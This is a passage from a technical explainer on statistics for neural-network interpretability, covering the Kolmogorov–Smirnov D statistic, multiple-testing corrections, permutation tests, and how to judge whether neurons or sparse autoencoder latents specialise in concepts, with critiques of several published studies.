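| 100 | 0.192 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 | 0.061 | 0.04 |
| 10,000 | 0.019 | 0.01 |
| 100,000 | 0.006 | 0.004 |

The approximation is less reliable when the groups are small and unequal. The statistician J. L. Hodges found it highly inaccurate for a group of 12 compared with groups of 13 to 18, as quoted in *Numerically more stable computation of the p-values for the two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov test* (Viehmann, 2021). Even for groups of 100 and 80, Smirnov's series gives a p-value of 0.544 for a D of 0.12, while Cui and colleagues calculated an exact value of 0.506. Computers can now count the arrangements directly for much larger groups than Hodges could. SciPy, a widely used Python library, adopted Viehmann's method for doing this without losing very small p-values to rounding.

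### Reading D as an effect size

Neuron studies often use thousands of inputs, and at that scale nearly every comparison is statistically significant. With 10,000 inputs per group, a D of 0.02 is significant at the 5% level, although the best brightness threshold would sort only 51% of the inputs correctly. Real features rarely have exactly the same distribution in two groups, whatever rule was used to select them. For example, if bright photographs tend to show more sky, a neuron that responds weakly to sky will have a slightly brighter top group.

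The p-values don't help rank these differences. With 1,000 inputs per group, a D of 0.1 has a p-value of about 0.00009, a D of 0.2 about 10⁻¹⁷ and a D of 0.4 about 10⁻⁶⁹. All three pass any sensible threshold, and the exponents mostly reflect the size of the dataset. D is the better number to put in the table because it estimates a quantity that does not keep growing as the analyst collects more data. The p-values can still show which entries are too close to chance to interpret.

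*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) uses D this way to check whether the activations of neurons in language models follow a normal, bell-shaped curve for inputs that share a concept. With so many activations, a significance test would have rejected the normal curve over trivial deviations. The paper instead counts a neuron's activations as close enough to normal if their D from the curve is below 0.1. Between 91% and nearly 100% of the neurons in a Llama model passed, depending on the dataset. This method compares one sample with a theoretical curve rather than two groups of inputs, and the 0.1 threshold is a convention. The same threshold would be too strict for small groups, where chance alone gives larger distances.

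That is also a reason to keep q the same for every neuron. Chance alone produces an average D of 0.12 when each group holds 100 inputs, but only about a third of that when each holds 1,000, so D values aren't directly comparable between neurons whose groups differ in size.

### Testing thousands of pairs

A results table for 512 neurons and 20 features has 10,240 entries. If none of the neurons responded to any of the features, about 512 entries would still be significant at the 5% level, an average of one false finding per neuron. If an analyst then showed only the strongest entries, the results would look convincing even though they were all false. False findings also tend to cluster, because neurons with similar activations have similar top groups, so a feature that happens to differ between the top and bottom groups for one neuron will often differ for the others.

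The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. Here it requires a p-value below 0.05/10,240, or about 0.000005, which keeps the chance of even one false finding in the whole table below 5%. With 1,000 inputs in each group, the correction less than doubles the critical D, from 0.061 to 0.114. Two groups of ten would fail even if they were completely separated, because their smallest possible p-value without ties is about 0.00001. An analyst needs at least eleven inputs per group.

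Knauer and Rodner (2026) faced a similar lower limit on p-values in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*. They searched 2,304 neurons of TabPFN, a model for tabular data, for neurons tied to single diagnostic codes in hospital records. They scored each neuron–code pair by how highly the neuron ranked among all neurons for that code and by how exclusively it was associated with the code. To correct for multiple comparisons, they multiplied the smaller of the two p-values by twice the number of pairs. A p-value based on a rank among 2,304 neurons cannot be below 1/2,304, so after this correction only exclusivity could make a pair significant. The best pair was significant in two of their four prediction tasks. They acknowledge that their p-values assume independent scores, which are unlikely because the neurons are in connected layers and the codes form a hierarchy.

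Most surveys of a network don't need to avoid every false finding. They can instead use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false findings among those reported. The analyst sorts the M p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last position k where the p-value is at most 0.05k/M, and reports the first k results. If 1,000 of the 10,240 entries have p-values below 0.0049, all 1,000 pass, and on average no more than about 50 of them should be false. The guarantee holds when the tests are independent or positively related in a certain technical sense.

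Researchers also have to choose which tests to correct together. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) applies the procedure separately within each task. The paper studies latents, the units of a sparse autoencoder, which is an auxiliary network that rewrites a layer's activations as a larger set of units, few of which are active at once. For the results table, the equivalent would be to correct each neuron's 20 features separately. This is reasonable for describing one neuron chosen in advance, but someone who searches the table for its most striking neuron should correct for all 10,240 tests.

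Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, controlled the false discovery rate in another way. He took the 512 most active latents of an autoencoder for the small language model Pythia-70M and tested which ones help predict whether a film review is positive. For each latent, he generated a "knockoff", an artificial variable with the same correlations to the other latents but no link of its own to the labels. A latent counted as a discovery if it contributed clearly more to the prediction than its knockoff. At a target false discovery rate of 10%, 129 latents qualified.

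Enkhbayar concludes that about three quarters of the latents carry noise or spurious correlations, which goes further than his test supports. A latent can fail the test because its signal is weak or because a correlated latent already supplies the same signal. He also drew the knockoffs from a normal distribution, which fits poorly when a latent is zero on many inputs. The 10% false discovery rate is an average over many repetitions, so it does not guarantee that at most 10% of these 129 are false.

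### Shuffling the activations

A permutation test replaces the formula for chance with a simulation. The analyst shuffles the activations among the inputs, forms new top and bottom groups, and recalculates D. Shuffling breaks any link between the neuron and the features but keeps every feature value, every tie and the group sizes. After R shuffles, of which r gave a D at least as large as the real one, the p-value is

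p = (r + 1)/(R + 1)

*Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) uses this formula for its scores. Adding one counts the real arrangement as one of the possible arrangements and prevents a p-value of zero.

The photograph example is small enough to check every way of dividing the twenty photographs into a top five, a bottom five and a middle ten. There are about 46.6 million, and D is at least 0.8 in 4.2% of them. If brightness were one of twenty features tested, we would expect about one feature per neuron to reach a D this high by chance.

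*Beyond pass or fail* (2026), a study of the Turing test, gives a more general reason for shuffling, which is that a score that cannot be negative is above zero on average even when there is no real effect. The table of chance averages shows this for D. Romano, Grassia and colleagues (2026) allowed for it in *ProtoGuide* when they judged whether artificially generated networks resemble real ones. They split the real networks 1,000 times, measured D between the two parts each time, and used the 95th percentile as the limit for the generated networks. They set a separate limit for each property, so about one comparison in twenty would exceed its limit by chance. The equivalent here would be to draw random pairs of groups from the dataset and measure D between them.

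A permutation test with 1,000 shuffles can't produce a p-value below 1/1,001. Passing the Bonferroni correction for 10,240 tests would take at least 204,799 shuffles. Controlling the false discovery rate takes fewer. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) combines 1,000 shuffles for each voxel, a small block of a brain scan, with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. Applied to the results table, that combination would yield findings only if at least 205 entries reached the smallest possible p-value.

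Alternatively, the analyst can shuffle all the neurons together by moving each input's full list of activations to another input, then recalculate the whole table and record only its largest D. After 1,000 shuffles, the 95th percentile of these maxima serves as a threshold that at least one D in the table would exceed by chance only 5% of the time. Keeping each list intact preserves the correlations between neurons, so the threshold is lower than Bonferroni's when many neurons behave alike.

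### Discrete features and related inputs

For a concept, which is either present or absent, D is the difference between two percentages. If 60% of the top images and 10% of the bottom images contain a crosswalk, D is 0.5. D also works for counts, such as the number of words in a sentence, but counts produce many ties. Ties tend to make the p-values from the standard formula too large, as they did for the photographs, and a permutation test corrects this.

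When categories have no natural order, D depends on the order in which the analyst lists them. Suppose half the top images are mainly red and half mainly blue, while the bottom images are 25% red, 50% green and 25% blue. D is 0.25 if the order is red, green, blue, but 0.5 if it is red, blue, green. To avoid this problem, the analyst can treat each colour as a separate concept or use the chi-squared test, which compares the count in each category with the count expected by chance. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) uses this test to find neurons that are active more often for some parts of speech than for others.

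All the p-values so far assume that the inputs are independent. *Ubiquitous proximity to a critical state for collective neural activity* (2021), a study of mouse brains, notes that D corresponds to a probability only under that condition, and uses it only as a measure of closeness. Tokens from the same document are not independent. Suppose each group contains 1,000 tokens from ten documents, with no document in both groups, and the feature is the year of publication. Each group then has ten independent values, not 1,000. D would be 0.6 or more by chance about 5% of the time, but the formula for 1,000 inputs gives a significance threshold of 0.061.

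The simplest remedy is to use one excerpt per document. To keep all the tokens, an analyst can instead shuffle the publication years among the documents and leave the tokens and their activations in place. Frames from one video and near-copies of one photograph need the same treatment. None of this changes D, but a D computed from ten documents is still a poor estimate of the D for another ten.

### Other measures of difference

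D is one of several measures an analyst could enter in the table. The difference in means is the simplest. The Mann–Whitney U statistic counts the pairs of one top and one bottom input in which the top input has the higher value, counting each tie as half. Dividing U by the number of pairs gives the AUC, and an AUC of 0.5 means neither group tends to have higher values. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (2023) uses this equivalence between U and the AUC to attach p-values to descriptions of neurons.

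The Wasserstein distance is the area between the two cumulative curves, whereas D is the largest gap between them. This area equals the average distance one would have to move the values of one group to turn its distribution into the other's. The Jensen–Shannon distance is computed by sorting the values into bins and comparing the fraction of each group's values in each bin with the average of the two groups' fractions. It ranges from 0 when the fractions are identical to 1 when no bin contains values from both groups.

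The table below shows the results of all five for the photographs and for four invented pairs of groups. For the Jensen–Shannon distance, each distinct value has its own bin.

| Bottom group | Top group | D | Difference in means | AUC | Wasserstein | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs: 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 5, 7, 8, 8, 9 | 0.80 | 3.4 | 0.94 | 3.4 | 0.89 |
| All 5.0 | All 5.1 | 1.00 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.1 | 1.00 |
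| All 5 | 98% at 5, 2% at 105 | 0.02 | 2.0 | 0.51 | 2.0 | 0.10 |
| Half 4, half 6 | Half 2, half 8 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 0, 2, 4, 6 | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.63 | 1.0 | 1.00 |

In the second row, the groups barely differ in brightness but do not overlap, so D is at its maximum. It would stay there if the top values were 9 instead of 5.1. The difference in means and the Wasserstein distance measure how far apart the groups are, but in the feature's units, so comparing them across features requires rescaling.

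Rare extreme values have the opposite effect. In the third row, two inputs in a hundred produce a difference in means of 2 but hardly change D. This makes D robust to measurement errors and corrupted files, but poor at detecting a feature that matters only for a small part of the top group. D is also relatively insensitive to differences at the ends of the range, where both curves approach 0 or 1 and so can't be far apart.

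The fourth row shows a difference in spread. The difference in means is zero and the AUC is 0.5, so neither would reveal a neuron with a U-shaped response, while D is 0.5. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses D to measure how well two sets of activations separate, and notes that it responds to differences in location, scale and shape. This breadth gives D less power than the AUC to detect a plain shift in small groups. The AUC is a good choice when the analyst expects a shift, and *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (2024) uses the Mann–Whitney test on 20 labelled neurons because it does not require a normal distribution.

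The last row could come from a neuron that tracks open quotations. If the feature is the number of quotation marks in an excerpt, the top group has odd counts and the bottom group has even ones. The Jensen–Shannon distance is 1 because it doesn't depend on the order of the values, whereas D is only 0.25. Not depending on order also makes the Jensen–Shannon distance suitable for unordered categories. Its weakness is that it depends on the choice of bins. Sorting the photographs into two bins, at most 6 and above 6, lowers the distance from 0.89 to 0.78. If the analyst measured brightness to ten decimal places and gave every value its own bin, the distance would be 1 for almost any two groups.

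All five measures compare one feature at a time, so they can miss a difference that exists only in a combination of features. Suppose the top group contains bright summer scenes and dark winter scenes, and the bottom group contains dark summer scenes and bright winter scenes. Brightness and season could each have the same distribution in both groups. Hara and colleagues handle pairs of numerical features by adding them together with random weights, measuring D on the sum, and averaging over many choices of weights. Twenty features form 190 pairs, so checking every pair adds substantially to the number of tests.

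### When D needs a sign

Because D is an absolute value, a neuron that prefers bright photographs can have the same D as one that prefers dark photographs. A signed version keeps the direction by taking the value of F_bottom(x) − F_top(x) where the gap is largest. It runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when the top group has the higher values. For the photographs, it is +0.8. Garcia-Gasulla, Parés and colleagues (2017) chose a signed D for this reason in *On the Behavior of Convolutional Nets for Feature Extraction*.

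The sign is necessary whenever the analyst compares neurons, averages over them or looks for groups with similar preferences. For a single neuron and a single feature, comparing the two means usually gives the same information. But the sign can mislead when the top and bottom groups differ mainly in spread. In the fourth row above, the top curve is 0.5 higher between 2 and 4, and the bottom curve is 0.5 higher between 6 and 8, so either sign would be arbitrary. Recording the largest gap in each direction avoids the problem. Smirnov worked with these one-sided gaps, usually written D⁺ and D⁻. For the photographs they are 0.8 and 0, which indicates a shift, while two large values would indicate a difference in spread or shape.

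## Comparing activations on inputs with and without a feature

Many studies run the comparison the other way. They split the inputs by a concept, such as whether an image contains a crosswalk, and compare the neuron's activations between the two groups. D, the AUC and the Jensen–Shannon distance can also be used here, but they then measure a difference between activations instead of feature values. The two directions can give very different results for the same neuron and dataset.

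### What Bayes' rule implies

Suppose that 1% of the images in a dataset contain a crosswalk, and that 90% of those images land in a neuron's top 10%. In a dataset of 10,000 images, 100 have a crosswalk, and 90 of these are in the top group of 1,000. The other 910 images in the top group have none, so only 9% of the top group contains the concept. Bayes' rule gives the same result for a dataset of any size:

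P(concept | top group) = P(top group | concept) × P(concept) / P(top group) = 0.9 × 0.01 / 0.1 = 0.09

Here P(A | B) means the share of B that also belongs to A.

Comparing activations on images with and without a crosswalk gives a much larger difference. Activations are above the boundary of the top group for 90% of the images with a crosswalk and for 910 (9.2%) of the 9,900 images without one. The cumulative curves of the two sets of activations are therefore 0.81 apart at that boundary, so D is at least 0.81. Comparing the top and bottom groups gives a D of at most 0.09, because D is then the difference between the shares of images with a crosswalk in the two groups.

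A common concept can produce the opposite pattern. Suppose 5,000 of 10,000 images show outdoor scenes. All 1,000 images in the top group are outdoor scenes, but the other 4,000 outdoor images are scattered at random through the rest of the ranking.

| | Crosswalks | Outdoor scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all images | 1% | 50% |
| Share of these images that are in the top group | 90% | 20% |
| Share of the top group | 9% | 100% |
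| D between activations with and without the concept | at least 0.81 | 0.20 |
| D between the top and bottom groups | at most 0.09 | 0.56 |

The first neuron detects crosswalks well, but most of its high activations occur on something else. The second probably responds to something found only outdoors, such as beaches.

The two shares are equal when the concept is as common as the cut-off fraction q. In MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in ten classes of similar size, they are roughly equal if q is 10%. Meegahapola, Kaplan and colleagues (2019), in *Prior Activation Distribution (PAD)*, recorded how hidden units in a network trained on MNIST respond to each digit, and found that most units in two layers were active for three or fewer of the ten. For data like these, the direction of the comparison matters much less than it does for crosswalks.

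### Descriptions that are too broad or too narrow

Each direction misses something different. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, illustrate this with six images, two of dogs and one each of a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a neuron that is active only on the dogs and the cat. The last column below adds D between the three active and the three inactive images.

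| Description | Share of active images that fit it | Share of fitting images that are active | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 67% | 100% | 0.67 |
| Cat | 33% | 100% | 0.33 |
| Pet | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Animal | 100% | 50% | 0 |

"Pet" and "animal" both fit all three active images, so those images alone are not enough to choose between them. The inactive images rule out "animal" because it fits them just as well. Looking only at the images that fit a description is not enough to tell "pet" from "dog".

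Oikarinen and colleagues treat the neuron's activity as the truth and the description as a prediction of it. Recall is therefore the share of inputs activating the neuron that contain a crosswalk, and precision is the share of inputs containing a crosswalk that activate the neuron. The names would be swapped if the neuron were treated as a crosswalk detector.

To test 18 measures for these blind spots, they took neurons with a well-fitting concept and randomly deleted half of the concept's labels, which makes it too narrow. In another test, they added as many false labels as there were true ones, which makes the concept too broad. A good measure should fall in both tests. The AUC between activations with and without the concept fell for nearly every neuron when they added labels, but for only 53% when they deleted them.

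This happens because most concepts are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images show a crosswalk, and a neuron is active on exactly those 100, always at the same strength, but only 50 of them are labeled. The 50 unlabeled crosswalk images are a tiny part of the 9,950 that now count as having no crosswalk, so the AUC falls only from 1 to 0.997 and D from 1 to 0.995, but the share of active images with the label drops from 100% to 50%. A neuron can therefore have a high D in this direction even if it responds to something twice as broad as the concept.

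### Image classes and convolutional networks

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues measured the signed D between a neuron's activations on one class of images and those on all the other classes. They ran eleven datasets through VGG16, a convolutional network trained on the ImageNet photo collection, and averaged each neuron's activations over all positions and ten crops of each image. This gave 12,416 activations per image, one for each neuron, and they calculated D for every combination of neuron and class.

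The highest values of D often made sense. The examples come from a slightly deeper network, VGG19, and a dataset of indoor scenes. Neurons with a very high D for the greenhouse class had plants, grass or fields in their top images, and one with a high D for cloisters had Gothic arches.

Strongly negative values of D were informative too. One neuron, whose top images show colourful flying animals on branches, had some of the lowest values for four species of dull-coloured birds that live near water. These values depend on the other classes in the dataset. If those classes had been trucks and teapots, the neuron would have barely activated on them either, and D for the four species would have been much closer to zero.

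Very few values of D were close to zero, and Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues concluded that most neurons help to distinguish most classes. Values near zero were rare partly because the classes were small. An ImageNet class in their study has 50 images, and with so few, chance alone produces an average distance of about 0.12, positive or negative. They estimated the noise by shuffling the class labels and finding the D at which the real classes exceeded the shuffled ones by the most neurons. For positive values, this threshold ranged from 0.07 for food photographs, with 250 images per class, to 0.185 for bird species, with about 59.

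Averaged over the eleven datasets, a real class had about 3,300 more neurons above the positive threshold than a shuffled class, and about 4,100 more below the negative one. (These averages come from the paper's table of thresholds; its text gives similar figures but swaps the two signs.) So more than half the neurons carry some information about a typical class. That is useful for building a classifier from them, but calling 3,300 neurons "greenhouse neurons" would not describe what each one responds to.

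### Toxic substructures

In *Interpretable Deep Learning in Drug Discovery* (2019), Preuer, Klambauer and colleagues asked whether hidden neurons detect toxicophores, parts of molecules that chemists associate with toxicity. They trained a network on about 12,000 molecules to predict twelve toxic effects. Its inputs recorded only which fragments of up to five atoms were present in each molecule, so the network had to combine fragments to recognise anything larger.

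They then took about 650 known toxicophores, each present in at least 20 of the molecules. For every pair of a hidden neuron and a toxicophore, they used a Mann–Whitney test to compare the neuron's activations on molecules with and without the toxicophore. After a Bonferroni correction, about 290 toxicophores were significantly associated with at least one neuron. Most of these first appeared in the early layers, and those that first appeared later tended to be larger.

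The 290 are toxicophores, not neurons, and Preuer and colleagues give no effect sizes for them. The text describes four hidden layers of 1,024 neurons each, which would mean about 2.7 million tests and a significance threshold near 0.00000002. At that threshold, a toxicophore found in 1,000 molecules could pass with an AUC of about 0.55, while one found in 20 molecules would need roughly 0.86. The 290 may therefore include common substructures that barely affect the neurons, and the other 360 may include rare ones with a strong effect.

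The tests support a weaker claim than Preuer and colleagues' conclusion that the neurons are detectors for such structures. Even if all 20 molecules with a rare toxicophore were in a neuron's top 10%, they would make up under 2% of that group. Neurons with random weights also mix molecular fragments, so the count would be more informative alongside the count for an untrained network.

### INVERT

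Bykov, Kopf and colleagues introduced INVERT, a method for labelling neurons, in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*. For each concept in a list, INVERT calculates the AUC between a neuron's activations on inputs with and without the concept. It then labels the neuron with the concept that has the highest AUC. In most of their experiments, the list consisted of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and 473 broader categories such as "truck". INVERT can also combine concepts with AND, OR and NOT.

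The highest AUC usually went to a single class, which covers only 0.1% of the images. To get broader labels, Bykov and colleagues set a minimum share of images that the label had to cover. Neuron 88 in a late layer of the image classifier ResNet18 received these labels:

| Label | Share of images | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck | 0.3% | 0.96 |
| Recreational vehicle OR truck, but NOT pickup | 0.7% | 0.92 |
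| Public transport OR motor vehicle, but NOT car | 1.6% | 0.82 |

The falling AUC does not make the narrowest label the best description, because that label covers only 150 of the 50,000 images, which could fill at most 3% of the neuron's top 10%. As the deleted crosswalk labels show, the AUC would hardly change if the neuron responded just as strongly to a few other kinds of large vehicle.

Choosing the best of many concepts also raises the AUC by chance. A neuron unrelated to any of the 1,000 classes would still reach an AUC of about 0.63 on its best class, with a p-value near 0.001. Bykov and colleagues report that their labels are significant at the 5% level, but the label of such a neuron would be too. The labels of neuron 88 are convincing because their AUCs are far above 0.63. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), a study of protein language models, assigns neurons to concepts in the same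 way but controls for this effect. It replaces each concept's tokens with randomly sampled ones and records the highest AUC that each neuron then reaches.

Bykov and colleagues checked INVERT's labels on output neurons, whose correct classes are known from the training labels. INVERT found the correct class for 73% to 87% of the neurons in three ImageNet classifiers. Network Dissection, an older method that compares where in the image a neuron is active with an outline of the object, found it for about 19%. However, Bykov and colleagues had to make the outlines from rectangular boxes, and the two methods did almost equally well on two networks trained with proper outlines. Training also pushes an output neuron to rank its own class above the others, which is what the AUC measures, but it doesn't push a hidden neuron to do this.

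INVERT is more persuasive when the analyst already suspects a particular concept. Some ImageNet classifiers rely on Chinese watermarks, which are common in photographs of cartons. The original list of concepts didn't include these watermarks, and INVERT labelled neuron 154 of ResNet18 "African chameleon". Bykov and colleagues then added 50 images with Chinese watermarks and 50 with Latin ones. The label changed to "Chinese text", with an AUC of 0.99, and the neuron has one of the three largest weights into the "carton" output. Looking only at the top-ranked images in the same dataset could easily have missed the concept, since 50 images can fill at most a tenth of the top 1%. But an AUC of 0.99 also means that about 500 other images rank above a typical watermarked image.

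*CoSy* extends the approach to free-text descriptions. It generates images from a description and compares the neuron's activations on them with its activations on other images, using the AUC and the difference in means. This requires no labels, but Oikarinen and colleagues point out that generated images cover only part of any concept. The comparison therefore favours descriptions that are too narrow, as does the test with deleted labels.

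### Sparse autoencoders and their base models

Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, compared several concepts at once. They wanted to know whether the latents of sparse autoencoders separate concepts better than the neurons of the language models they come from. For each neuron and each of k concepts, such as four news topics, they estimated the distribution of activations. They then measured how far apart the k distributions are with a generalised Jensen–Shannon distance:

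distance = √((H(M) − average H(fᵢ)) / log₂ k)

Here fᵢ is the distribution for concept i, M is the average of all k distributions, and the entropy H measures how spread out a distribution is. As with two groups, the distance runs from 0 to 1. The score of a layer is the average over its neurons or latents. For the model Gemma-2-2B and two of its autoencoders, the scores were:

| Concepts | k | Base model | About 16,000 latents | About 65,000 latents |
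|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 4 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| News topics | 4 | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Emotions | 6 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Named entities | 7 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Encyclopedia categories | 14 | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.68 |

The same pattern appeared in a second model, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. Where the scores were higher, Fereidouni and colleagues could suppress one concept with less damage to the others (r = 0.77).

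The size of the improvement is hard to interpret because a neuron scores 1 whenever all its activations belong to one concept, however few activations there are. A latent active on a single news article would therefore count as perfectly separated. For the news topics, the average would rise from 0.37 to 0.71 if 54% of the latents were active for only one topic and the rest were no better than the base model's neurons. Some of those latents might specialize in a topic and others might just rarely activate, and the average does not distinguish them.

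Fereidouni and colleagues also used Bayes' rule to estimate the probability that a given activation came from a given concept, assuming that all the concepts are equally common. Suppose an activation is three times as likely for an adverb as for a noun. If adverbs and nouns are equally common, the probability that the word is an adverb is 75%. If nouns are ten times as common, it is 23%. The assumption does little harm when deciding how strongly to suppress an activation, but it would mislead someone trying to work out what the activation indicates about ordinary text.

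The score also requires a label for every input, which *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) names as its main limitation. It misses any feature that is not on the list being tested.

### Choosing a direction

Comparing the top and bottom groups is the right choice when the analyst wants to know what a high activation indicates about an input. It also suits numerical features such as sentence length, which an analyst would otherwise have to cut into "long" and "short". But the answer depends on how common each feature is in the dataset. In the original dataset, 1% of all images and 9% of those above the activation boundary contain a crosswalk. If half of all images contained one and the neuron responded as before, 91% of those above the same boundary would contain one. The dataset should therefore resemble the inputs the analyst wants to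 understand.

Splitting the inputs by a concept is better when the analyst starts with a concept, such as watermarks, and is looking for the neuron that best detects it. With this split, D and the AUC do not depend on how common the concept is, so the analyst can deliberately collect a few hundred examples of it and compare them with ordinary inputs. Rare concepts can still be detected, although their estimates are noisier.

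Claiming that a neuron responds to crosswalks and little else requires both shares, 90% and 9% in the example. An analyst who has only the first can calculate the second with Bayes' rule, given how often crosswalks appear in ordinary images. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend measures that penalise both kinds of error, such as the correlation between the activation and the concept label. They tested how well each measure ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones for neurons whose function they already knew, where a perfect score is 1. Correlation scored 0.88, INVERT's AUC scored 0.76, and the share of highly activating inputs that contain the concept scored 0.67. Many of the tested neurons were output neurons, so the margins may differ for hidden ones.

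## When a neuron counts as specialised

A neuron's profile is its row in the results table, the list of its D values for all the measured features. The neuron counts as specialised if one feature, or one family of related features, has a high D and the rest have low ones. Here are three invented profiles, with five features of photographs and 1,000 photographs in each group:

| Neuron | Brightness | Contrast | Redness | Sharpness | Number of people |
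|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| C | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

Neuron A is specialised in brightness. The best brightness threshold would put 85% of its photographs in the correct group, while a threshold on any other feature would do so for at most 54%. Neuron B's groups differ in four of the five features. Neuron C's largest value, 0.07, has a p-value of 0.015, which rises to about 0.07 after a Bonferroni correction for the five features, so we have little reason to think it responds to any of them. It could still respond strongly to something the analyst didn't measure, such as dogs.

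Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues produced a similar table, but they compared activations inside and outside each image class. Researchers in physics and astronomy have found specialised neurons in other ways, such as plotting activations against a known quantity.

### Scoring a profile

An analyst with hundreds of neurons needs a number to sort their profiles by. One option is the gap between the largest and second-largest D in each profile. Another is the largest D divided by the sum of all D values in the profile.

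| Neuron | Largest D | Gap | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| C | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.28 |

Both scores identify neuron A as specialised, but neither distinguishes neuron B, which responds to several things, from neuron C, which responds to none of them. The largest D does distinguish B from C, so it should be reported alongside the score.

The scores also depend on which features the analyst measured. If the table had fifteen more features that neuron A doesn't respond to, each with a chance value of about 0.04, the neuron's share would fall from 0.73 to 0.45, but its gap would stay the same. Adding one near-copy of brightness, such as the average green value, could shrink the gap to almost nothing. Neither score has an agreed threshold. Unless the scores of a whole layer form two separate peaks, any boundary between specialised and unspecialised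 neurons is a convention, and the analyst should choose it before looking at the results.

*TopK Language Models* (Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues, 2025) used entropy to summarise a much longer profile: a neuron's average activation on each token in a vocabulary of 32,000. Most layers of the models it studied keep only the 64 largest activations at each token and set the rest to zero. A neuron here is one coordinate of the model's internal state. For each neuron, the averages were divided by their sum, and the entropy was calculated from the result. With natural logarithms, the entropy runs from 0, for a neuron active on a single token, to 10.4, for one equally active on all of them.

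In standard models with 24 layers, the token entropy was about 9.3 to 9.5 in the first layers and 8 to 9 near the output. In the sparse models it was 6 to 7. Takahashi and colleagues interpret this as stronger specialisation, but much of the difference could come from the rule that sets activations to zero. If an untrained model with 1,024 neurons per layer kept 64 of them active, chosen only by the current token, an average neuron would be active on a sixteenth of the vocabulary, or 2,000 tokens, and its entropy could be at most 7.6. With 2,048 neurons per layer the limit would be 6.9, and the wider of the two sparse models did have the lower entropy.

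### Comparing with an untrained network

Neurons with random weights have profiles too, and their D values can be far from zero. To see why, split a first-layer neuron's weighted sum into a part that depends on the average input, m, and a part that depends on how the inputs differ from that average:

z = b + m(w₁ + … + wₙ) + w₁(x₁ − m) + … + wₙ(xₙ − m)

If the inputs are pixel values, m is the image's brightness. Random weights almost never add up to exactly zero, so z depends on brightness even before training. Suppose brightness varies half as much between photographs as pixel values vary within one, and all the distributions are bell-shaped. A neuron whose random weights have a sum of typical size would then have a D of about 0.6 for brightness at q = 10%.

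A permutation test cannot show whether a high D comes from training. Shuffling the activations shows what D would be if they were unrelated to the inputs, but even an untrained neuron's activations depend on its inputs. With 1,000 photographs in each group, a D of 0.6 would pass any significance test, but that would not show what the network learned.

The remedy is to run the same dataset through the same network with fresh random weights, then recompute the whole table using the same features and q. Repeating this with several sets of random weights gives a range of D values for each feature and layer. A trained neuron's D for brightness is evidence of learning if it exceeds, say, 95% of the untrained values in the same layer. If it doesn't, the neuron may still respond to brightness, but training may not be the reason.

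This baseline matters most for features that are close to a sum of the inputs. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) examines a network that classifies jets, the sprays of particles produced in collisions. The paper fits a linear formula to each layer's output to predict properties of the jet. The formula already explains 88% of the variation in jet mass at the embedding layer, before the network has combined any information across particles, and 97% one layer later. The paper attributes this to jet mass being nearly a sum over the particles. These figures describe whole layers, so jet mass could be easy to recover even if no single neuron specialised in it.

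Comparing a neuron's activations before and after training cannot replace the baseline. *Massive Activations in Graph Neural Networks* (2024) makes this comparison with the KS statistic. If training only made all of a neuron's activations larger, the statistic could be close to 1 even though the ranking of the inputs and the neuron's whole profile would be unchanged.

### Neurons that follow magnetisation

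A small network from physics shows how much a random neuron can already do. In *Parameter diagnostics of phases and phase transition learning by neural networks*, Suchsland and Wessel (2018) trained networks to recognise whether a simulated magnet was above or below its critical temperature. They used the Ising model, a grid of spins that each point up (+1) or down (−1) and tend to align with their neighbours. The magnetisation, which is the average of the spins, is close to 1 or −1 in a cold magnet, where most spins point the same way, and close to 0 in a hot one, where the directions are mixed.

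Suchsland and Wessel trained a network with four sigmoid hidden neurons on 50,000 grids of 32 by 32 spins. It classified 98% of grids correctly. Each neuron's weighted sum varied almost linearly with the magnetisation. One neuron was active on grids magnetised downwards, two on grids magnetised upwards, and the fourth on grids magnetised downwards or not magnetised.

For grids of spins, m in the formula above is the magnetisation. A grid with every spin up gives a neuron the sum b + (w₁ + … + wₙ), and one with every spin down gives b − (w₁ + … + wₙ). In a dataset containing only such grids, half of each kind, any neuron, trained or not, would have a D of 1 for magnetisation unless its weights added up to zero. Training makes a difference on the disordered grids. With random weights, a disordered grid typically produces a sum about as large as an aligned one, so hot and cold grids end up mixed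 in the ranking.

The trained weights looked like noise with a slight preference for one sign. With 1,024 spins, that preference is enough for magnetisation to determine most of the ranking. If the average weight is a fifth of the weights' standard deviation, a fully aligned grid produces a sum about six times as large as a typical disordered grid does.

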